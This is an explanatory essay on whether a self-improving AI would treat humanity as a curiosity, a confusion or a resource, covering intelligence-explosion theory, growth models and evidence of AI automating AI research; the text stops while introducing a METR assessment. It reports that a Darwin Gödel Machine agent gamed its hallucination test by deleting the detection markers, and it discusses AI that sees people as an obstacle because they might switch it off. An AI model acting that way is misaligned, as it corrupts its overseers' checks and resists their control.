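# Would a Self-Improving AI Treat Humanity as a Curiosity, a Confusion or a Resource?

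## What is being asked about a self-improving AI and humanity?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system, called its successor, which then helps build a better one still. If each successor is also better at building AI than the one before, progress might speed up until years of advances arrive in months or less. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It could end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task.

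A self-improving AI might find people interesting (curiosity), misunderstand them (confusion), or have a use for them as workers, raw material or even computing hardware (resource). These three labels are ordinary words with no established theory behind them, and they don't cover every possibility.

### What "improving its own code" can mean

Today's most capable AI systems can do many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, calls such systems general-purpose AI. Each is built around a model, which is a very large collection of numbers (the weights) plus a fixed recipe for doing arithmetic with them. A language model takes in text as numbers, then multiplies and adds to produce probabilities for the next word or piece of a word.

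A training program, rather than a person, sets the model's weights, which start out random. The program shows the model a stretch of text with the next piece hidden, compares the model's probabilities with the piece that came next, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have done better, and shifts the weight a little that way. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A later phase, post-training, adjusts the weights further with narrower material, such as examples of good answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check. Ordinary code called scaffolding, which programmers can read line by line, passes messages to the finished model, lets it run searches and programs, and stores its notes.

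An AI system could therefore "improve its own code" by editing the scaffolding, for instance by writing a better tool for searching its notes. This leaves the weights unchanged and takes effect at once. It could instead change the training process, by choosing better data or finding a faster way to adjust the weights, which means paying for another round of training. AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play by learning from its own games while its basic design stayed the same. Or the system could design a new model, with a different sequence of calculations and perhaps different chips to run it on.

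Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use slightly different categories in *From AGI to ASI*. They compare better designs to genetic evolution, and reusable products such as tools, proofs and training data to culture. They also add cooperation, in which agents that specialise free up resources that can support more agents and more specialisation. They note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm, hunt or gather to survive.

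The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, noticed that if each generation of a self-improving AI replaces most of the source code, it becomes hard to say what the "self" is. It may be more accurate to say that the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. Whether the goals would stay the same is a separate and large question.

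A recursively self-improving system would have to get better at improving itself. Yampolskiy illustrates self-improvement that falls short of this with a program that makes other programs run faster, which its owner then applies to the program's own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and a few passes later the gains stop. By this definition, buying more memory does not qualify, but engineering a faster type of memory would.

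### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than itself, these could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Retellings often omit his condition, included in an extract in Gizmodo, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

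Good (1962) had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then moving up to that of a human baby and, at a little more expense, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He noted that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

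Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as a chain of premises. There will be AI at about the human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only if no disaster, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Chalmers also assumed, for the sake of the argument, that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. The last premise has attracted the most work since, because being able to design a slightly better machine does not guarantee rapid improvement. The speed depends on how much each round of improvement helps with the next, which researchers study with models of growth.

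Good left open what kind of machine would do the improving. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a "seed AI", which its makers would design for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He contrasted this with human culture, which has accelerated because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, even though the brains acquiring it have hardly changed. In a seed AI, the gains would also improve the system that does the learning. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work early on, with self-improvement taking over only once the system already had considerable intelligence.

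Present models are not seed AIs in this sense, because their builders did not design them to understand and rewrite themselves. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an older reference entry, held that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks for that reason. Good's guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry looks closer to how the field has developed. A neural network can contribute to its own improvement by writing research code, proposing experiments and preparing training data for the next model, without editing its weights one at a time. The improvement loop then runs through a laboratory of people and computers rather than a single program rewriting its source code.

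### Agents, goals and alignment

An agent is a system that selects actions for the sake of some outcome. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute) adopts the AI researcher Shane Legg's definition of intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't require an agent to have feelings. Good made the point in 1962 with homing missiles, which behave as if they had motives. Asking what an AI system "wants", or how it "regards" people, means asking what its behaviour steers towards and what part people play in that, which is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

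A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. A man running for a bus wants to catch it so he can reach the theatre, and he wants to reach the theatre so he can see his daughter in a play. Seeing her is roughly his final goal. The bus is instrumental, because he would forget about it if a neighbour offered him a lift. The same test applies to an AI system that keeps people around. If it keeps them only as a means to another goal, it will keep them only until a better means is available.

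Many writers expect agents with very different final goals to share some instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources.

An aligned system has the goals and conduct that its developers intended, and a misaligned system does not. A misaligned system may be merely useless rather than hostile. Developers can also intend bad things, so an aligned system may not be good for everyone.

Writers define superintelligence differently, and some definitions are more demanding than others. MIRI uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The choice of definition affects when superintelligence is expected to arrive, but it matters much less for what such a system would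 do with people, since on either definition it could out-plan any individual. Neither definition makes the system all-powerful, and Genewein and colleagues stress that physical and mathematical limits would still apply.

### Curiosity, confusion, resource and the alternatives

**Curiosity** means that the system values people as objects of interest. It would seek to observe or understand human history, languages, behaviour or brains. This interest would not necessarily make it kind, since a collector who prizes a rare beetle may still kill it for the collection.

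**Confusion** means that the system has a wrong or unstable idea of what people are or what they want, or remains uncertain about it. In an example from MIRI's FAQ, a superintelligence instructed to maximise human happiness might find it easiest to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The system is confused if it believes that people want this. If it correctly predicts that they would be horrified but goes ahead because its goal includes only happiness, it understands people and the mistake is in the goal. The result is the same for the people in the jars, but more knowledge about people would help only in the first case.

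**Resource** means that the system values people only as a source of matter, energy, computation, labour or information. Yudkowsky's version, which MIRI repeats, is that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The consequences for people depend heavily on which resource the system needs. If it needed human labour, it would have a reason to keep workers alive and reasonably healthy, but it would have no such reason if it wanted their carbon.

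The categories of curiosity and resource overlap when people are a source of information. A system might study people closely because it needs to predict what they will do, then lose all interest once its predictions were good enough. That system would be using people as a resource. A curious system would value learning about people for its own sake, though it too might eventually run out of things to learn.

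The possible attitudes also include care, indifference and seeing people as an obstacle. A system that cares has people's welfare among its final goals, which is roughly what MIRI's term "Friendly AI" aims at. An indifferent system gives people no weight either way, but it can still be deadly. The Singularity Institute dismissed resentful, rebellious robots as science fiction and argued that the plausible danger arises because human survival requires scarce resources. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest have no use for the ants and nothing against them. People do matter to a system that sees them as an obstacle, because they might switch it off, compete with it or build a rival.

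One system could combine several of these. It might depend on human technicians at first, see them as a threat once it could do without them, and keep an archive of human culture throughout because it found it interesting. It might also care about people but be badly wrong about what is good for them. So evidence for one answer is not necessarily evidence against the others.

### Separate links in the argument

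The claim that a self-improving AI would turn people into computing hardware combines at least three predictions: that AI improving AI leads to an explosion in capability, that the resulting system has goals of a certain kind, and that those goals make human bodies worth using as hardware. People who reject the claim often have only one of these predictions in mind.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens is a separate question from what goals the resulting AI systems would have. Without an explosion, superintelligence might still arrive more slowly, and Genewein and colleagues describe three other routes to it: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating AI agents. A slower arrival would give people valuable extra time to test and correct systems, but it would not determine the systems' goals. Nor would progress necessarily be slower if developers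 learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. Chalmers separates the two issues for this reason. He ties the likelihood of an explosion to the nature of intelligence, and whether it would be good or bad to how intelligence relates to values.

Someone could also grant both an intelligence explosion and a strange final goal, but deny that a brain would be a useful computer for a machine that can design its own chips. That would remove one use for people, but an indifferent system could still cover farmland with power stations.

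Doubt about each claim lowers the probability of the whole prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three claims has an even chance of being true, given the ones before it. The full prediction then has a probability of one in eight. The other seven-eighths includes worlds where people flourish or AI stalls, but also worlds where people come to harm in some way the original prediction did not mention.

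The links also partly depend on each other. For example, Good's selfish machine would hold back the intelligence explosion because its goals would keep it from designing its own replacement.

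## Could AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to help enough with the next one. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones. Because this was slightly more than one, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

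Yudkowsky used the uranium analogy only to illustrate that returns on reinvestment can have a threshold. Low returns would produce a "fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses achieve only slightly more than one would. With middling returns, AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the world economy. With high returns, an AI system could quickly become far more intelligent by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers. Models of growth define the threshold more precisely.

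### From research labour to a growth exponent

Let A measure how good AI software is, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. A simple model of AI that contributes to its own improvement is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. If p is exactly one, A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below one, A keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above one, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote, or a singularity.

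To find out what p might be, most recent work borrows an equation for research in general, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times faster, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A drops by about a quarter each time A doubles. With a fixed team of human researchers, the growth rate would therefore keep falling.

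AI changes this because better software can also mean more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers, C, and A measures how much research it does per computer. Then L = CA, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a workforce of AI researchers might be. OpenAI's computers can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for error. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems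 as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. Better software speeds up research by enlarging the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which takes away β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Researchers use r for two different quantities. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the growth exponent, which this section calls p. Most other researchers use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β, as this section does. Both p and r exceed one exactly when λ exceeds β, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5.

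A measures efficiency rather than intelligence, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord suggests calling this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also spend its research effort on becoming more intelligent. But more labour may be a poor substitute for better labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinite copies of the early language model GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world.

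### A worked example

Suppose the computers stay fixed, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. Efficiency starts at one and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year if the rate never changed. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 15%. The table compares this case with one where λ and β are equal and one where their values are swapped.

| Years | Efficiency if λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | Efficiency if λ = β | Efficiency if λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
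|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3.6 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 5.4 | about 1,000 | 42 | 16 |
| 6.5 | about 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 7.2 | no limit | about 150 | 32 |

In the accelerating case, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 6.5 years and becomes infinite at about 7.2 years. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls to half its starting value by 7.2 years, although efficiency still rises 32-fold.

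The three cases are nearly the same after one year. Someone who could measure AI efficiency only to within 10% would struggle to tell an explosion from a slowdown at that point, and real measurements are less precise.

### Very fast growth without an infinity

The vertical line at 7.2 years is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. Exponential growth describes an animal population well until food or space runs short, and accelerating growth in AI would also meet limits. Computers can only run so fast, and researchers can't solve some problems until they have solved others. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite software progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

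Even if a model of accelerating progress stops being accurate well before infinity, the change it describes up to that point can be enormous. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after AI has taken over AI research, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. In the worked example, progress is already ten times faster once efficiency has risen 100,000-fold.

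Some quantities could also reach infinity without anything strange happening. If A is the average time a system works before making a mistake, an infinite value just means the system no longer makes mistakes on that kind of task.

Ord worked out when growth has an asymptote if its speed is any function f(A), rather than just kA^p. The time needed to gain a little more A is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote. It is finite for f(A) = A^1.2 but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though the growth rate in the second case still rises without limit. A then grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. It would overtake any ordinary exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. This might occur if A were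 the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they benefited slightly from each other's discoveries.

Growth of this kind looks like a rare exception if improvement is continuous. In reality, an AI system has to finish building a successor before the successor can help. The time for one full round is the generation time. If every round takes three months, there are four rounds a year, and each adds a finite amount to A. A fixed generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, because A is finite on any given date, however large the gains become.

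Getting one requires fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite period. If each round took half as long as the one before, this would be possible, since two years plus one year plus six months and so on adds up to four years. But shrinking rounds aren't always enough, because one year plus half a year plus a third of a year and so on has no finite sum. Timing also mattered in Fermi's reactor, where a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without them, a reaction sustained at the same 1.0006 would have doubled the neutron count every tenth of a second.

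Ord therefore considers growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote to be the default kind of intelligence explosion. He also concludes that monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that an asymptote was coming, because whether there is one depends on the whole future course of growth.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort and compared it with how quickly software in each field became more efficient. r is one if doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and two if it quadruples efficiency. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold for an explosion. But the 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for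 computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI did all AI research. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They start with training efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times faster than today. This assumes that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

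The λ value of 1.40 looks too high. If λ accounts for duplicated effort, it should be at most one, whereas 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Lowering λ to one while keeping r the same would lengthen the 17 months to about 23. Acceleration would still be rapid, but its speed depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is only their ratio.

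The data have deeper problems. Counting papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. The number of researchers also rose along with computing power, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues think this would make the estimates too high for a world with fixed computing power. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the estimates too low. They also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on how efficiently developers can run it.

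Using a different method, Ho and Whitfill also got a lower estimate of r from OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power since late 2022. Weighting the growth of each input by its share of the research budget gives growth in research effort of about 1.15 a year on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 1.1 for efficiency. That puts r at roughly 0.96. The available evidence therefore doesn't clearly place r above or below one.

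### Will ideas become too hard to find?

Diminishing returns are the most basic reason to doubt an explosion. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth (which p above one produces) a strong assumption. In the worked example, λ has to stay above β for nearly 17 doublings of efficiency before progress is ten times faster. An estimate of r from past data gives little evidence about whether λ would stay above β for that long.

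In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer and novelist Naam (2026) argues that AI may have to keep getting better at research just to maintain the present pace of progress. He calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance far faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

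Naam draws on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), but the paper's own calculation puts the threshold much closer. It takes both research inputs and algorithmic efficiency to have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about one. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Engineers' reports suggest that the figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents appeared.

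On those numbers, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger. Both calculations imply that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but they differ by a factor of three or more on how far away it is. Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's contribution has been rising recently, so today's gap is weak evidence about the next few years.

Sceptics often point out that AI needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in performance. But whether a gain counts as steady depends on the scale. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate, but Ord explains that because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a given player have grown exponentially. An intelligence explosion depends on how much extra research a better system can do, which test scores do not measure directly.

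### Do experiments need more computing power?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computers. If AI labour multiplied but the supply of computers did not grow, most of the new researchers might end up waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers might need fewer experiments because they design better ones. Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output. This cuts their estimates of r by a factor of three, to between about 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold. If progress cannot continue without more experiments, no value of r is high enough for an intelligence explosion.

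*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to answer that question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. How much more of it companies bought per employee in response shows how easily one can replace the other, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, labour can stand in for computing power, and the ordinary condition (λ greater than β) applies. If it is below one, a fixed stock of computers limits research, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves.

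Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of how easily research labour can replace computing power. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which implies that labour could readily replace it. But the largest models also grew during those years, and useful experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, the elasticity was about zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

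Neither answer deserves much confidence. The paper used only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Its only figure for the split between research and training compute was for OpenAI in 2024, and it applied that figure to every company and year. The version that counts experiments therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments companies had enough compute to run never changed.

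The answer depends mainly on how well results from small experiments apply to large models. If small experiments are enough, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, and the supply of experiments grows along with the AI workforce. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, efficiency gains make both bigger and the number of experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues find evidence on each side. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains only at large scale.

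Even if computing power is a bottleneck, the speed-up could be large. On one assumption about how labour and computing power combine, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, equivalent to a year's progress every 12 days. With a tighter bottleneck, the speed-up would be smaller.

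These models also hold the stock of computers fixed, which is reasonable only over a short period. The stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could add to an acceleration, although they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### What if some tasks resist automation?

Suppose people have to do a tenth of AI research. If AI makes the other nine-tenths instantaneous, research goes ten times faster. Further improvements in AI then don't speed it up until AI can do some of the remaining tenth. An explosion can therefore stall on a few tasks that AI can't do, such as choosing which questions are worth researching.

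Tadepalli built a model around this problem, with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Without capability gains, the tasks that only people can do slow down the research, and without efficiency gains, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

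In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still occur if the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli estimated how quickly it is shrinking using the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under his central assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still done by people.

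The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed one for an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The simulations do suggest that stubborn tasks are the smaller obstacle. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. But the model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it does not address the objection about experiments.

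Progress could also come in temporary spurts. If training a model involves two processes and AI can speed up only one, total efficiency rises rapidly at first, then levels off once the other process uses nearly all the resources. Some improvements also have natural ceilings. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

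An explosion in AI research might not produce one in general intelligence. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check their answers, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research. Biology depends more on slow, expensive experiments in the physical world. A system could therefore become superhuman at designing algorithms while its other abilities improved much more slowly.

### Could long training runs set the pace?

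A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every successor needs its own run, the time between generations can't be shorter than that run, however clever the researchers are.

Developers can shorten the wait by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, or by giving it better tools and scaffolding, without retraining it from scratch. Training itself could also get faster. Past improvements in algorithms have made runs and experiments more efficient, and on that basis Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that further improvements could keep speeding them up. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

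Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system might redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model underneath stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, settle into a very fast but steady exponential once that time could get no shorter, then level off as improvements ran out.

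A floor of this kind would prevent an asymptote, but progress might still be too fast to manage. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

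## How far can AI improve itself today?

The claim that AI already improves itself can mean three things. The first is that AI helps people do AI research, and the evidence for this is overwhelming. The second is that this help makes better AI systems arrive sooner than they otherwise would. There is good evidence of this at one company, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Nobody has shown AI doing the third, which is to run the whole process without people by choosing the research, carrying it out and training its own successor.

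People can draw very different conclusions from the same facts if they don't keep these claims separate. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who take AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### A program that edits its own code

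The Darwin Gödel Machine comes close to being a program that literally rewrites itself. It is partly named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems, where even the effect of adding a simple testing tool depends on how the underlying model uses it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with trial and error.

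Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and scaffolding written in Python. At first the scaffolding has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high test scores have a better chance, as do those with few offspring, and no agent's chance ever falls to zero.
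2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have added many of the new features. One let the agent view a file a few lines at a time instead of all at once. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a second model to choose the best attempt.

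Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improved agents were also better at making improvements by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version's gains soon tapered off, so the full system did benefit from having improved agents make later changes. The archive also helped. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, it reached its best agent even though two of that agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

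This feedback was narrowly limited, because the loop never changed the weights of the underlying model (mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic), the rules for choosing parents or the tests. When Zhang and colleagues combined the evolved scaffolding with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% with the original scaffolding. The new tools therefore also helped a model that hadn't written them, but that better model came from Anthropic's training, not the loop.

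The loop also improves whatever the test measures, which may not be what people want. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to reduce hallucinations in which the model claimed to have used a tool when it had not. Their scoring code relied on special markers to detect these false claims. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detection without solving the problem. The archive records every change, so people could trace how the agent did this.

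Later systems have refined the search. Most earlier systems based each edit on a single agent's record on a single task, typically a recent failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares related agents under controlled conditions to find which inherited pieces of code made a difference, and it beat the methods it was tested against on both SWE-bench and Polyglot. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two other recent systems on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Those systems used different models from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from self-editing. Another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only if it passes a hidden evaluation, which should make the test harder to game.

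### How much AI research does AI do?

Outside these experiments, AI helps improve AI in company laboratories, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives internal data from one of them. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent in February 2025.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much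 AI helps them.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase overall research output. Coding is only part of research, so output should rise by less than eightfold. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone more than double it. He assumed that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling.

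Three of Anthropic's measurements go beyond writing code. In one, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so real training runs did not become 52 times faster. But every model took the same test, so comparing their results is still informative.

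In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings with each other.

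The agents spent a total of 800 hours on the problem, at a computing cost of only about $22 an hour. That is about ten times the 80 hours that two people might put in over a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method closed nearly all of the gap in the experiment, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the method was not a general solution.

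The hardest ability to measure is research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

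In those moments, the person had chosen badly. In another 127 moments where the person's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models are improving, but these results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

AI is also working with less supervision. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using code-running agents in training, evaluating and securing its future models, and Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. These statements show how widely the companies use AI, but not how much faster it makes them. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some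 of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

### Is AI progress speeding up as a result?

More code and more experiments count as feedback only if they bring better AI sooner. The best outside evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

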